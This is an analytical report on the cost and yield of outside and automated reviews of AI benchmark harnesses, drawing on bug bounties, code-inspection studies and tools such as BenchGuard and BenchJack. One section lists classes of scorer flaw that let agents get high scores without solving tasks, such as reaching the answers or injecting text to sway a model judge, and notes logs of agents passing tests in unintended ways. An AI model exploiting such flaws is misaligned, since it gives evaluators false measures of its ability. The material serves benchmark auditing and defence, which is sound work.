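ERROR (Estimating the Reliability and Robustness of Research), a programme at the University of Bern, pays people to find mistakes in scientific papers. It is modelled on bug bounties, the rewards that technology companies offer for reporting faults in their software. According to the University of Bern's *ERROR* page, the programme began in February 2024 with 250,000 Swiss francs and runs until January 2028. Its staff choose influential papers, starting with psychology, find a suitable reviewer for each and judge how serious any reported errors are.

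Reviewers receive a base fee of up to 1,000 francs (about $1,100 in 2024) and a bonus that grows with the severity of the errors they find. Authors receive 250 francs for taking part and another 250 if the reviewer finds no errors or only minor ones. Malte Elson, who leads the programme, set out these terms in a column quoted on Slashdot.

The programme plans 100 reviews, with an average budget of 2,500 francs each, including the cost of running the programme. Dementia Researcher's *Cash for catching scientific errors* reports that the first review came out in May 2024 and found only minor errors. The programme intends to estimate how common errors are and whether paying for error detection is worth the money, but a single review provides almost no evidence of how common they are.

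Paying by severity discourages reviewers from padding a report with remarks about variable names, which made up much of what reviewers raised at Lucent. It also gives them a reason to exaggerate small errors, so someone else has to judge severity. In psychology, that can require judging what a paper really claimed. Judging an error in a scorer could be simpler, because someone can correct it, score the stored replies again and measure how much the result changes. Even that method would have underestimated the importance of METR's penalty term, which made little difference when METR introduced it and much more later.

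ERROR reviews a paper only if its authors consent, because reviewers need their data, code and other materials. Pesquisa FAPESP, a Brazilian science magazine, reported that two selected papers' authors had declined. Authors who suspect a problem in their work may be the most likely to refuse. If so, the papers under review will contain fewer errors than other influential papers. A company asked to open its private harness to outsiders could refuse for the same reason, or to protect its test questions.

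The Institute for Replication makes its checkers co-authors of the joint study whether or not they find a mistake, and many say they take part to learn about replication and meet other researchers. This removes the temptation to exaggerate errors, and the institute also tells teams that their goal is not to prove a paper wrong. But if a paper looks sound after the first day, the team has little to gain from reading the remaining scripts closely. Someone commissioning an outside review could pay reviewers for their time and require evidence of what they examined, such as written answers to questions about the code.

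### What carries over to evaluation code

Most of these checkers used the same methods as the authors whose work they checked. A labour economist who knows nothing about a particular school reform still knows how economists estimate the effect of one. In a harness review, the equivalent would be an AI researcher who had not worked on that harness. The paper author and reviewer interviewed about an early ERROR review in The Transmitter's *Bounty hunting for blunders* also worked in the same area. The rate of 26 papers in 110 therefore comes from checkers whose knowledge was equivalent to knowing AI evaluation, and complete outsiders might well find fewer errors.

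An outsider could have found some of the major errors. Anyone who can program can count the rows, notice that half are duplicates and compare the total with the sample size in the paper. An outsider could also check the treatment labels against a list of who received the treatment, if the authors supplied one.

The incomplete model is harder. It involved difference-in-differences, a method that compares the change in a group that received some treatment with the change in a group that did not. The basic formula is

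*y* = *a* + *bT* + *cA* + *d*(*T* × *A*)

Here *y* is the outcome, *T* is 1 for the treated group and 0 for the other, *A* is 1 after the treatment and 0 before, and *d* is the effect. For example, if average test scores rise from 60 to 70 in a group of treated schools and from 50 to 55 in an equally large untreated group, the effect is 10 − 5 = 5 points. If the programmer leaves out *bT*, the model doesn't account for the treated schools' higher starting scores. It fits a starting score of 55 to both groups, and the estimated effect is 15 points.

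A programmer without statistical training would have no reason to notice that the term was missing unless the paper printed the formula. They could then find the error by comparing the formula with the code term by term. This is consistent with the prediction that outsiders do best when they have a reference document, but it doesn't test that prediction, because every team at the institute had a published paper to work from.

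Those papers seem to have been fairly good references. IZA reports that 7% of teams found the paper so unclear that it hindered their robustness checks. But even a clear paper leaves things out. *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), which has AI agents reproduce social science results, includes a useful rule for comparing a paper with its code. The code contradicts the paper only if both address the same point and disagree. If the paper doesn't mention what the code does, the difference counts as an omission.

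Outside reviewers of a harness could sort their findings by the same rule, reporting contradictions as defects and omissions as questions for the author. If a benchmark's paper contains little detail about scoring, a large share of the findings will probably be questions, and someone with evaluation knowledge will have to read the answers.

Differences in reviewing time also limit the comparison. The student who proposed paying junior researchers to check AI safety papers expected each paper to take 10 to 25 hours. The institute's teams had about three members and spent an average of 13 days on each paper, usually with working code and feedback from the authors. A single outsider with two days and a longer program is unlikely to match their results.

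## Automated audits of benchmarks

The Institute for Replication's teams spent days on each paper. A language model can read a benchmark task and its scorer in minutes, usually for less than a dollar. Outsiders are therefore worth hiring mainly to find errors the model would miss. In the institute's experiment, AI-led teams detected fewer major errors than teams without AI, but several research groups have since built tools for auditing benchmarks.

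In 2024, OpenAI trained "critic" models to point out bugs in code that other models had written. *BENCHGUARD* (Tu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites that work as evidence that a model can find defects that people have overlooked.

### Comparing the parts of a task

The tool BenchGuard audits benchmarks whose tasks require an agent to write and run a program. For each task, it takes the instruction, a reference solution (a program whose output counts as correct), the evaluation script and the settings of the computer environment. It sends all four to a language model in one request, with directions to check them against one another and merge duplicate findings. It also runs a few conventional checks. The output is a list of suspected defects, each with a severity, the relevant lines of code and the model's estimate of the probability that the defect is real. BenchGuard drops findings with estimates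 below 30%.

One finding comes from BIXBench, a bioinformatics benchmark. The task is to calculate the correlation between gene length and average expression (how active a gene is). The reference solution first drops every gene whose readings total less than ten, but the instruction doesn't mention this step, so an agent that follows it may get a different answer and fail. Noticing the extra line takes no knowledge of biology, so outsiders should be able to find such mismatches too. Tu and colleagues think benchmark authors miss these mismatches because their own choices seem obvious to them. Carver similarly suggested that experts fill in the gaps in a design.

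Wang, Bianchi and colleagues give the model more freedom in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026). Their tool, Auto Benchmark Audit, starts with only a benchmark's name and web address. One agent downloads the files and works out which belong to each task. A second agent opens them, runs commands where necessary, and reports each fault with its evidence and a suggested repair. The tool sorts faults into three kinds.

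| Kind of fault | What is wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt omits or obscures something needed to pass | The prompt asks for sorted records, but the test accepts only one order, which the prompt never specifies |
| Environment | The computer lacks something the prompt assumes | The prompt tells the agent to use a program that nobody installed |
| Evaluation | The scorer rejects right answers, accepts wrong ones or has a wrong reference answer | The test rejects correct output because it lacks a final line break |

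The auditing agent checks a task for faults by considering how five competent developers in the field would solve it from the prompt, without seeing the tests. It reports a fault if the tests would reject most of their solutions. It rates the fault as major if no amount of expertise could make up for information missing from the prompt, or if the tests check something other than what the prompt specifies.

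Wang, Bianchi and colleagues ran the tool on 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported at least one major fault in 25.7% of the tasks and only minor faults in another 15.1%. Major faults were least common in mathematics (13.2% of tasks) and coding (14.1%), and most common in medicine (41.5%) and in safety and alignment (42.2%). In mathematics most of the faults were in the instructions, while in safety about half were in the evaluation, which often relies on a model judge or a complicated scoring guide.

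These rates are based on the tool's output. People checked a sample from 12 prominent benchmarks, but none were in the medical or safety groups, so nobody has confirmed the two highest rates. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues also found that removing every flagged task raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified by 9.9%. This shows that the flagged tasks affect reported scores, but not that they are faulty, because removing any tasks that models tend to fail would raise the average.

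### How many known defects the tools find

BenchGuard's best-known result is from ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 data-analysis tasks. The benchmark's creators and nine subject specialists had already reviewed the tasks several times. BenchGuard still helped find 12 defects, which the creators then confirmed, and some of these made a task impossible. This is good evidence that careful review by insiders misses serious defects.

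The detection rate on these 12 defects is poor evidence of how many defects BenchGuard misses, because BenchGuard itself found the 12. Claude Opus 4.6 identified ten of them, and each of the other four models identified seven. If the benchmark contains another 12 defects that no model noticed, Opus found ten of 24.

The BIXBench test is fairer, because experts had already revised 17 of the 50 tasks. Tu and colleagues split those revisions into 24 issues. Together, the five models exactly matched 20 of them, or 83.3%, at a total cost of $14.38. The best single model matched 13, or 54.2%. To get the higher figure, a user has to review 383 findings from the five models, many of them duplicates. Another language model decided which findings matched. Some of BenchGuard's developers also work for Phylo, the company that published the revised tasks, so the test was not fully independent.

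Most of the defects in both tests were not in scoring code.

| Location of the defect | ScienceAgentBench | BIXBench subset |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 7 | 21 |
| Reference solution | 4 | 3 |
| Evaluation script | 1 | 0 |

Only one of the 36 defects was in an evaluation script, so the 83.3% measures how well five models together detect unclear questions and, to a small extent, faulty reference solutions. It is almost no evidence that they can find errors in evaluation scripts, such as an extraction rule that stops at a comma.

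Auto Benchmark Audit has faced a better test. The maintainers of Terminal-Bench 2, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, had proposed a batch of repairs without having seen the tool's findings. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues divided the repairs into 21 issues and checked how many their tool had found. For this test, it could also read records of agents' attempts at the tasks. Sorting their published list by kind of fault gives this breakdown:

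| Kind of fault | Issues | Found | Partly found | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | 10 | 9 | 0 | 1 |
| Environment | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluation | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |

The tool found two thirds of the issues, including nearly all of the unclear instructions but fewer than half of the evaluation faults. Seven faults is a small sample, and one of the two environment faults the tool found is listed as one that the maintainers' repairs did not address. Still, the result suggests that a harness owner should not expect such a tool to find scoring errors as reliably as it finds vague prompts.

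The tool also reported faults in 11 tasks that the maintainers had not changed. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues reviewed 11 findings from the seven most serious of these tasks and judged eight correct, one partly correct and two wrong. Both the maintainers and the tool had therefore missed real defects, and a commissioner would find more by using both than either alone.

On benchmarks that the tool audited both with and without records of agents' attempts, it flagged more tasks as having major faults when it had the records. Without them, it rated only 53% of those faults as major, on average.

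Auto Benchmark Audit did slightly better than BenchGuard on the two BenchGuard test sets when both used the same model. Each matched ten of the 12 ScienceAgentBench defects, but Auto Benchmark Audit matched 15 of the 24 BIXBench issues and BenchGuard matched 13. The underlying models are from early 2026, and newer ones may well find more.

### Proving a flaw by running the scorer

When an audit lists suspected defects, someone still has to decide which are real. BenchJack, a tool presented in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), avoids some of this work by demonstrating the flaw. It looks for ways to get a high score on a benchmark without doing the tasks. It uses the benchmark's code to map how the evaluation works, searches for eight classes of flaw, and tries to build a working exploit. The score the benchmark reports shows whether the exploit worked,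 so no expert has to judge that.

The classes are:

- The agent and the scorer share an environment.
- The agent can reach the answers.
- The scorer runs the agent's output as code.
- Text in an answer can influence a model judge.
- The scorer matches text too loosely.
- The scoring logic has gaps.
- The scorer trusts results that the agent could have changed.
- The agent has permissions that the task does not require.

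BenchJack reported 219 flaws across ten popular benchmarks and obtained near-perfect scores on nine of them without solving any tasks. Most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. The number of flaws is therefore a bad guide to how much a score could change, since one flaw that affects every task can change it more than dozens that affect one task each.

The working exploits confirm only the flaws they use. BenchJack reported the rest of the 219 flaws without that confirmation, and some cannot be exploited alone. Wang, Li and colleagues also acknowledge that they have not shown that leading models use these exploits in normal evaluations. CAISI searched logs and found agents passing tests in unintended ways, but in far fewer tasks than BenchJack could exploit.

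BenchJack also looks only for undeserved passes, whereas the comma error in the theatre example marks correct answers as wrong. A tool designed to raise the score is unlikely to detect such an error.

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Veritas*, tested benchmarks' official scorers by giving them answers of known quality. For a software repair, these might be the correct repair, an empty one, and the correct repair with one of its added lines removed. A sound scorer should pass the first and fail the second. It should usually fail the third too, but people have to decide whether the missing line mattered. The researchers also repeated runs to see whether verdicts changed, and deleted individual checks from a scorer to see whether any of their test answers would reveal the loss. They report that these tests exposed defects in the official scorers of six benchmarks.

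This procedure suits outsiders because someone with little knowledge of AI can take a correct reply supplied by a specialist, write it in five different ways and check whether the harness accepts all five. The specialist may also have to decide whether an unusual version should count.

Repairs to a benchmark also need testing. After a coding agent patched the flaws BenchJack found, nearly all of the original exploits stopped working. But when BenchJack searched again, the share of exploitable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four of the ten benchmarks. Three rounds of repair brought that share below 10% on those four. On several of the others, the agent being tested still shared an environment with the scorer, which a small code change could not fix. Fagan's rule that a team should reinspect heavily changed code seems just as sensible for benchmarks.

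Wang, Li and colleagues turned the eight classes into a checklist of 30 yes-or-no questions that people can use without the tool. The checklist would give outsiders the record of past errors that they lack. Following Parnas and Weiss, a commissioner should ask for the line of code that supports each answer.

### A perfect score on a tuned catalogue

Another automated pipeline examined 13 widely used benchmarks in 2026. It combined a language model with conventional code analysis and produced 45 exploits with working demonstrations. Its developers also collected 50 known problems from public reports about three benchmarks and improved the pipeline until it detected all 50.

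The 45 demonstrations are useful evidence, because each one either works or doesn't. The perfect score on the catalogue is much less informative. Suppose the first version of a tool finds 30 of 50 known problems, and its developers write a new rule for each of the 20 it missed. The tool now finds all 50, but if each new rule matches only the problem it was written for, the tool might still find only 30 of 50 new problems. The developers probably wrote some rules that apply more widely, but a score on the problems they studied cannot show how many.

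A fair test uses problems that played no part in developing the tool. Zhang and colleagues tested Veritas, a tool that writes new scorers for tasks, in this way. They designed it using tasks from two benchmarks and added two others only after finalizing the design. Agreement with the official verdicts, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.79 and 0.72 on the benchmarks used for the design and 0.47 and 0.55 on the new ones. Seven competing tools also did worse on the new benchmarks, so part of the drop is because the tasks were harder. Even so, the first two figures alone would have overstated how well Veritas performs on new benchmarks.

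A harness owner might also ask a model to write a second scorer and investigate every disagreement with the first. In those results, when AI-written scorers were wrong, they mostly rejected correct solutions, so many of the disagreements would be false alarms, especially for complicated tasks.

### Finding bad items from the pattern of answers

Reviewers can use statistics to find suspicious test items without reading any code. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) searched the results of many models on the same benchmark for items with unusual patterns of right and wrong answers. Experts then checked those items.

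The method assumes that a benchmark's total score captures everything that matters about a model's ability. It follows that the chance of a correct answer has the form

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*θ* − *z*)))

where *θ* is the model's ability and *z* is the difficulty of the item. Whatever the difficulty, a more able model has a better chance. Success on one item should therefore go together with success on the others, and an item for which the opposite is true deserves a second look.

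In this invented example, six models answer five arithmetic questions, the last of which is the theatre question from the first section. A 1 means the harness marked the answer correct.

| Model | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Theatre item |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
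| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The three models that did best on the first four items all failed the theatre item, and the other three passed it. The correlation between the theatre item and the score on the other four is −0.89. This may be because the better models wrote "1,260" and the weaker ones "1260". A reviewer can't confirm this from the table, but can use it to decide which replies to read first.

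Truong and colleagues applied a more elaborate correlation, calculated between pairs of items, to nine benchmarks. Experts then reviewed the 50 most suspicious items in each. In the benchmark where the method did best, they confirmed flaws in 42 of the 50 (84%). On GSM8K, the method helped find 16 invalid questions that an earlier expert revision had missed. Some flaws were in the grading. For one item, the scorer accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", although the question gave prices to two decimal places.

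The 84% would be more informative if experts had also checked 50 randomly chosen items from each benchmark. On GSM8K, Truong and colleagues judged about 30 of the first 100 questions invalid, 28 of them because of grading. A reviewer who checked 50 random GSM8K questions might find about 15 invalid ones without using any statistics.

The method also needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, made by at least ten organisations, which a new harness or one written for a single paper will not have. Even with enough data, the method can't detect a defect that affects every model in the same way. If the reference answer is wrong and every model fails the item, there is no pattern to find. The method would also miss a score that was divided by the number of replies received instead of the number of questions, because this error changes the final score but not the marks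 for individual items. An unusual item may also be valid but test a different skill from the rest.

### False alarms

People have to confirm the findings of nearly all these tools. The table shows how often people confirmed them, or how often the findings matched corrections experts had already made.

| Tool and findings checked | Confirmed | Confirmed at least partly |
|---|---|---|
| BenchGuard, 31 findings by its best single model on BIXBench | 39% | 68% |
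| Auto Benchmark Audit, 56 major faults | 73% | 91% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit, 30 minor faults | 63% | 83% |
| Auto Benchmark Audit with agents' records, 25 major faults on SWE-bench Verified | 92% | 96% |
| *Fantastic Bugs*, 50 items from its best benchmark | 84% | Not reported |

The figures are not directly comparable. BenchGuard's figure counts a finding as wrong if the experts did not make the same correction, although some of those findings may be real defects. For example, all five models reported that one reference solution silently omitted two samples, which the expert revision had not mentioned. But the figure covers only the 17 tasks that the experts revised, so the best model's 35 findings on the other 33 tasks count neither for nor against it.

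Truong and colleagues also had a language model review the first 100 GSM8K questions before any expert saw them, and they report a precision of 98%. Precision is the share of flagged questions that are really invalid, and it cannot be 98% when only about 30 questions are invalid. The figure more likely means that the model classified 98 of the 100 questions correctly, which would still be a good result. However, GSM8K is easy for current models, and its most common flaw was a formatting problem that anyone can recognise.

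A false alarm can be persuasive. Auto Benchmark Audit reported that a task accepted only a link to someone's personal copy of a project, although the instructions required an official source. It cited the files and line numbers and explained why an agent that followed the instructions would fail. A human reviewer disagreed with the finding. Tu and colleagues estimate that a false alarm takes an expert only a few seconds, which seems optimistic when the expert has to open the files and follow an argument like that one.

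The audit tool's own code can also contain errors. *Beyond LLM Judge* (2026) describes automated checks of mathematical statements translated into a formal language. In one dataset, eight of the 12 flagged statements had real defects. The other four were false alarms, which the researchers attribute to errors in adapting their checking program to the dataset.

### What outsiders could add

Language models lack some of the weaknesses of outside reviewers, such as limited subject knowledge. One answer key in MMMU-Pro, a test that combines pictures and text, lists a royal palace as the place for which Fra Angelico painted a fresco. Auto Benchmark Audit flagged the answer because he painted it for a convent, and a human reviewer agreed. A programmer reading the scoring code would have had no reason to question the answer. A model can also check thousands of reference answers in subjects from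 art history to chemistry, which would otherwise take many specialists.

Models seem less dependable at finding faults in code that runs without error messages but gives a wrong result. In a 2026 test, neither AI models nor people working with them reliably found faults planted in machine-learning research code.

According to Zhang and colleagues, 93 developers screened 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and flagged 61.1% because their tests could reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified came from those that passed. A year later, 26 of the 500 still had the opposite fault, tests that accepted wrong solutions. Auto Benchmark Audit, working from the files alone, later reported major faults in 21 of the 500, though nobody has confirmed them all. The developers were reading short, separate programming tasks, which is easier than following a calculation through a whole harness. But the screening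 shows that programmers can find many instances of a common fault when they know what to look for.

A commissioner could run an automated audit first and give outsiders its findings to check. A programmer can settle a claim that the scorer rejects "$7.00" by running the scorer on that reply. If a finding says that a biology task needs a filter the instruction doesn't mention, the programmer can confirm that the filter exists, but a biologist has to decide whether any competent solver would have used it. Outsiders should also read some of the scoring code before they see the tool's findings, because checking a list of suspected errors will not reveal errors the tool missed.

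## Estimating the cost and yield of an outside inspection

Anyone who has already run an automated audit needs to know how many more defects outside reviewers would find and how much they would cost. Nobody has measured either for evaluation code, so this estimate uses a hypothetical harness with 2,000 lines of code and 20 defects that can change a score. The reading speeds and wages come from published sources. The number of defects and the chances of finding them are guesses, and readers can substitute their own.

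### The cost of reading 2,000 lines

At Fagan's rates for systems code, each member of a four-person team spends 16 hours preparing (2,000 ÷ 125) and about 13.3 hours in meetings (2,000 ÷ 150). The team therefore needs about 117 person-hours before anyone repairs a defect.

Fagan's own total for a four-person inspection is lower, at 90 to 100 person-hours, but it must refer to roughly 1,000 lines. He does not state how much code it covers, but his rates work out at about 99 person-hours per 1,000 lines for design, including the overview and rework, and about 75 for code. For 2,000 lines of code, his rates give about 149 person-hours, which is the 117 hours above plus 32 hours of rework.

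In May 2025 the median American software developer or tester earned $64.44 an hour, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Software Developers, Quality Assurance Analysts, and Testers*. Employers also pay for benefits such as leave and insurance. The bureau's *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026) puts wages at 70% of private employers' labour costs, which implies a full cost of about $92 an hour.

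| Basis for the estimate | Person-hours for 2,000 lines | Cost at $92 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Fagan's rates for systems code | 117 | $10,800 |
| The same rates without meetings | 64 | $5,900 |
| Aetna's rates for a business application, four people | 26 | $2,400 |
| Median of published code inspections | 22 | $2,100 |

The last row uses the median from *A Literature Survey of the Quality Economics of Defect-Detection Techniques* (Wagner, 2006), which is about 11 staff-hours per 1,000 lines. This may be too low, because some of the underlying figures may count only one team member's time. The smallest total in the survey, 6.67 hours per 1,000 lines, is exactly what one person would spend in meetings at Fagan's rate.

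Leaving out the meetings would save 53 person-hours, or about $4,900, but it is uncertain how many defects the team would miss as a result. Porter and colleagues cite one estimate that inspectors first find about 25% of defects in the meeting, and a study of 50 design inspections that put the share at about 5%. Fagan thought inspectors found most defects in the meeting. If that is also true of outside reviewers, the saving would not be worth the missed defects.

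Reviewers may also charge more than $92 an hour. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) reports that METR pays the people it times on its tasks $50 to $100 an hour, plus bonuses of $25 to $150 an hour. At those rates, 117 hours would cost between $8,800 and $29,300. The programme at Bern that pays for errors found in scientific papers spends less, with bonuses capped at 2,500 francs, according to Dementia Researcher, or about $2,900 at the exchange rate of the time. At $92 an hour, that would pay for about 31 hours, enough for a review at Aetna's speed but not at Fagan's.

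These figures don't include the time the harness's developers spend answering questions, which could be considerable when the reviewers are new to the field.

### The number of defects outsiders would find

Twenty defects in 2,000 lines is a pessimistic assumption. Hatton, in *Defects, Scientific Computation and the Scientific Method*, puts the usual range for released software at 1 to 10 defects per 1,000 lines, so a harness of this size would typically have 2 to 20. Hatton also warns that people count lines differently and that researchers know far more about how many defects software has than about how those defects affect results.

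The expected yield of a review is the number of defects in each group multiplied by the chance of finding one, added up over the groups:

expected yield = *n*₁*p*₁ + *n*₂*p*₂ + *n*₃*p*₃ + *n*₄*p*₄

This estimate uses the same groups as the earlier sorting of recorded defects, but leaves out defects that only running the program would reveal. All the defect counts and chances in the table are assumptions, and each chance is for a whole team of four.

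| What a reviewer needs | Defects present | Outsiders' chance | Outsiders find | Insiders' chance | Insiders find |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code alone | 8 | 0.5 | 4.0 | 0.5 | 4.0 |
| Reference document | 6 | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Evaluation knowledge | 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Subject knowledge | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Total | 20 | | 6.9 | | 8.8 |

Insiders here are people who work on AI evaluation and know the harness. In the table, they are assumed to be no better than outsiders at finding defects when the code or a reference document is enough, and much better when the task requires knowledge of evaluation. They are assumed to be only a little better when it requires subject knowledge, because experts in testing models are seldom also experts in a subject such as virology.

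The outsiders find 6.9 of the 20 defects, a detection efficiency of about 35%. If the benchmark has no usable reference document, their chance of finding each of the six defects that depend on one might fall from 0.4 to 0.1, and they would find only 5.1 defects in total. Supplying the document would therefore help them find 1.8 more defects, over a quarter of the 6.9 total, and the commissioner may only need to email the benchmark's authors to get it.

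An efficiency of 35% is close to the mean of 34% in Wagner's survey, where the median is 30% and the range is 8.5% to 92.7%. *Evaluating Capture-recapture Models with Two Inspectors* (El-Emam and Laitenberger, 1999) cites another literature review that put the average for design and code at 57%. But many of the inspectors in such studies knew the product, so the assumed chances may be too high for outsiders.

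The chance of finding a defect visible in the code, taken as 0.5, also varies a lot by type of defect. In a study by Basili and Selby, cited by Wagner, inspection found about 71% of errors in computation and 65% of errors in initial values, but only 21% of errors in data. A wrong denominator may therefore be much easier to see than a list that is out of order. Wagner knew of only this one study, and he warns against generalising from it.

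This estimate implies a low rate of finding defects. At Fagan's rates, 6.9 defects in 117 hours is 0.06 an hour, while the lowest rate in Wagner's survey is 0.16 and the median is 1.18. At Aetna's speed, the team would find about 0.26 an hour, still well below the median. One explanation is that companies usually inspect fresh code, which has more defects to find (Aetna's inspections found 38 per 1,000 lines). The developers of a harness in use have already fixed the faults that stopped it running, and the estimate counts only defects that can change a score. Each defect found costs about $1,570 at Fagan's rates and $350 at Aetna's. If the harness had two defects instead of 20, in the same proportions, these costs would be ten times as high.

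### Outsiders, insiders and mixed teams

The yield of a team of two outsiders and two insiders is harder to estimate, because it depends on how much reviewers of the same kind duplicate each other's work. Two simple assumptions give a low estimate and a high one.

For the low figure, suppose that each of the four reviewers notices or misses a defect independently of the others. Four outsiders miss a defect that needs evaluation knowledge 90% of the time, so two outsiders miss it about 95% of the time (√0.9). Two insiders miss it about 71% of the time (√0.5). The mixed team misses it when both pairs do, which is 67% of the time, so it finds 33% of these defects. The same calculation for all four groups gives a yield of 8.0.

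For the high figure, suppose that two reviewers of one kind find as many defects as four, as the Lucent experiment suggested. Replacing half of an outside team with insiders then doesn't reduce what the outsiders find. The mixed team misses a defect that needs evaluation knowledge only 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% of the time, and its total yield is 12.5. This yield is probably too high, since some defects are hard for everybody to find.

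| Assumptions | Outsiders | Insiders | Mixed team |
|---|---|---|---|
| As in the previous table | 6.9 | 8.8 | 8.0 to 12.5 |
| No reference document (chance falls to 0.1 for outsiders and 0.3 for insiders) | 5.1 | 8.2 | 6.8 to 10.9 |
| A specialist's questions raise outsiders' chance on evaluation defects to 0.3 | 7.7 | 8.8 | 8.3 to 12.9 |
| Insiders overlook what they are used to (chances of 0.3 with the code alone and 0.2 with a document) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 6.7 to 11.0 |

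Outsiders find more defects than insiders only in the last row. Insiders are expected to find 1.9 more of the defects that require evaluation and subject knowledge. The other two groups contain 14 defects, so outsiders find more overall if their chance of finding each of those defects is higher than the insiders' by more than 1.9 ÷ 14, or about 14 percentage points.

Non-experts had an advantage almost that large, 13 percentage points, in Carver's design inspections, but the documents may explain it. At Lucent, colleagues from other projects did worse than the insiders. The first row is therefore a better guess than the last, though it may still overestimate how well outsiders do.

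A specialist's questions narrow the gap between outside and inside reviewers but don't close it. Even if the questions made outsiders as good as insiders at finding evaluation defects, outsiders would find 8.5 defects and insiders 8.8.

Under the starting assumptions, insiders find 28% more defects, so outsiders find more per dollar if an insider's hour costs over 28% more than an outsider's, which means above about $117. Insiders may also be unavailable at any price, because the people who know a particular harness well often wrote it and have other work to do.

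Whether a mixed team beats an all-insider team depends on how much the insiders' findings overlap. If insiders tend to find the same defects, the third and fourth add little, and the money would be better spent on two outsiders. If each additional insider finds new defects, replacing two of them with outsiders loses about 0.8 of a defect. A commissioner could check this by having the reviewers submit separate lists and counting the shared entries.

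### Estimating what two reviewers missed

Separate lists also make it possible to estimate the defects that nobody found, using the capture-recapture method that the Lucent researchers tried and dropped. Suppose reviewer A finds eight defects, reviewer B finds six, and four are on both lists. B has found four of A's eight, or half. If B is equally good at finding the defects that A missed, B's six must be about half of all the defects, which makes 12:

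total ≈ (8 × 6) ÷ 4 = 12

Together they have found 8 + 6 − 4 = 10 different defects, so about two remain. With numbers this small, a slight change in the overlap can change the estimate a lot. If only three defects were on both lists, the estimated total would be 16, with 11 found and five remaining.

El-Emam and Laitenberger recommend a correction by Chapman that adds one to each count and subtracts one at the end, so that it gives an answer even when the lists have nothing in common:

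total ≈ (9 × 7) ÷ 5 − 1 = 11.6

With no overlap, Chapman's version would give 62. This is a reasonable warning that two people have found only a small share of the errors, though nobody should treat it as a measurement.

The larger problem is that the method assumes every defect is equally easy to find. Suppose the harness with the 12 estimated defects contains another eight that can be found only with knowledge of evaluation or the subject, and both reviewers are outsiders who lack it. Their lists stay the same, so the estimate is still 12, but the true total is 20 and ten defects remain instead of two. The reviewers' agreement shows only that they have found nearly all the defects that outsiders can find.

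The effect is weaker when outsiders have a small chance of finding the difficult defects. Two separate outside teams with the chances assumed earlier would each find 6.9 defects on average, with about three on both lists. The formula then gives 6.9 × 6.9 ÷ 3.0, or about 16, when the true number is 20. An outside team and an insider team would produce an estimate of about 19. Two insider teams would also produce about 19, because insiders' chances vary less from one kind of defect to another.

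El-Emam and Laitenberger simulated 1,000 inspections of code with 30 defects for each of 48 combinations of reviewers and defects. When two equally able reviewers looked for defects that were all equally easy to find, the typical estimate with Chapman's correction was 3% too low. When a third of the defects were very hard to find, it was 33% too low. When two thirds were very hard to find, it was 57% too low, or about 13 defects instead of 30.

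Real inspections give similar results. *Quantitative Evaluation of Capture-Recapture Models to Control Software Inspections* (Briand, El Emam and colleagues, 1997) applied several versions of the method to NASA's requirements experiments, where the researchers knew the true number of defects. With fewer than four inspectors, no version was accurate enough, and the estimates could be far too low.

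A biased estimate can still lead to the right decision. El-Emam and Laitenberger give the example of a document with 30 defects, of which inspectors find 20. An estimate that is 20% too low puts the total at 24 and the detection efficiency at 83% instead of 67%. If the organisation requires at least 57%, both figures meet the requirement, so it correctly accepts the inspection. In their simulations, using Chapman's estimate to decide whether to inspect again worked better than the usual practice of never inspecting again.

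When two outsiders inspect the code, their shared blind spots are likely to make the estimate of remaining defects too low. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to continue inspecting, but a low one is weak grounds for stopping.

Another check is to plant known errors and see how many the reviewers find, although Briand and colleagues report an objection that planted errors are much easier to find than natural ones. A specialist in AI evaluation could reduce this problem by planting copies of real defects from other harnesses, including some that require evaluation knowledge to find. If two reviewers missed all of that kind, they would have a shared blind spot that isn't apparent when their lists of errors match.

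### When the review is worth its cost

The usual economic case for inspection is that early repairs cost less than late ones. Fagan held that correcting an error early in a project costs a tenth to a hundredth as much as correcting it late. In Wagner's survey, the median repair takes about two staff-hours after a code inspection and 28 after release. At $92 an hour, finding a defect before release would save about $2,400. A review of a harness that people already use comes too late for much of that saving.

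Silent errors weaken the case further because Wagner's model would assign almost no value to finding them. The model values finding a defect by multiplying the future costs avoided by the probability that the defect would have caused a failure in use and that someone would have detected and fixed it. People rarely detect silent errors, so this probability is close to zero. This makes sense for repair costs, since nobody pays to fix an error they never discover. But a wrong score can mislead people even if nobody discovers it. For a harness, the relevant probability is the chance that the defect leads someone to a wrong decision.

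The break-even rule is therefore to commission the review if

*E* × *q* × *L* > *C*

where *E* is the number of extra defects the review finds, beyond those that tests and automated audits find, *q* is the chance that one such defect would cause a wrong decision, *L* is the loss from that decision, and *C* is the cost of the review.

Only the extra defects that an outside review finds should count toward its value, because automated audits are cheap. Tu and colleagues spent under $15 on 50 tasks. If tests and an audit have already caught half of what the outside reviewers would find, the review adds 3.45 defects. To justify the cost, each must be worth at least $3,100 at Fagan's rates, or $700 at Aetna's.

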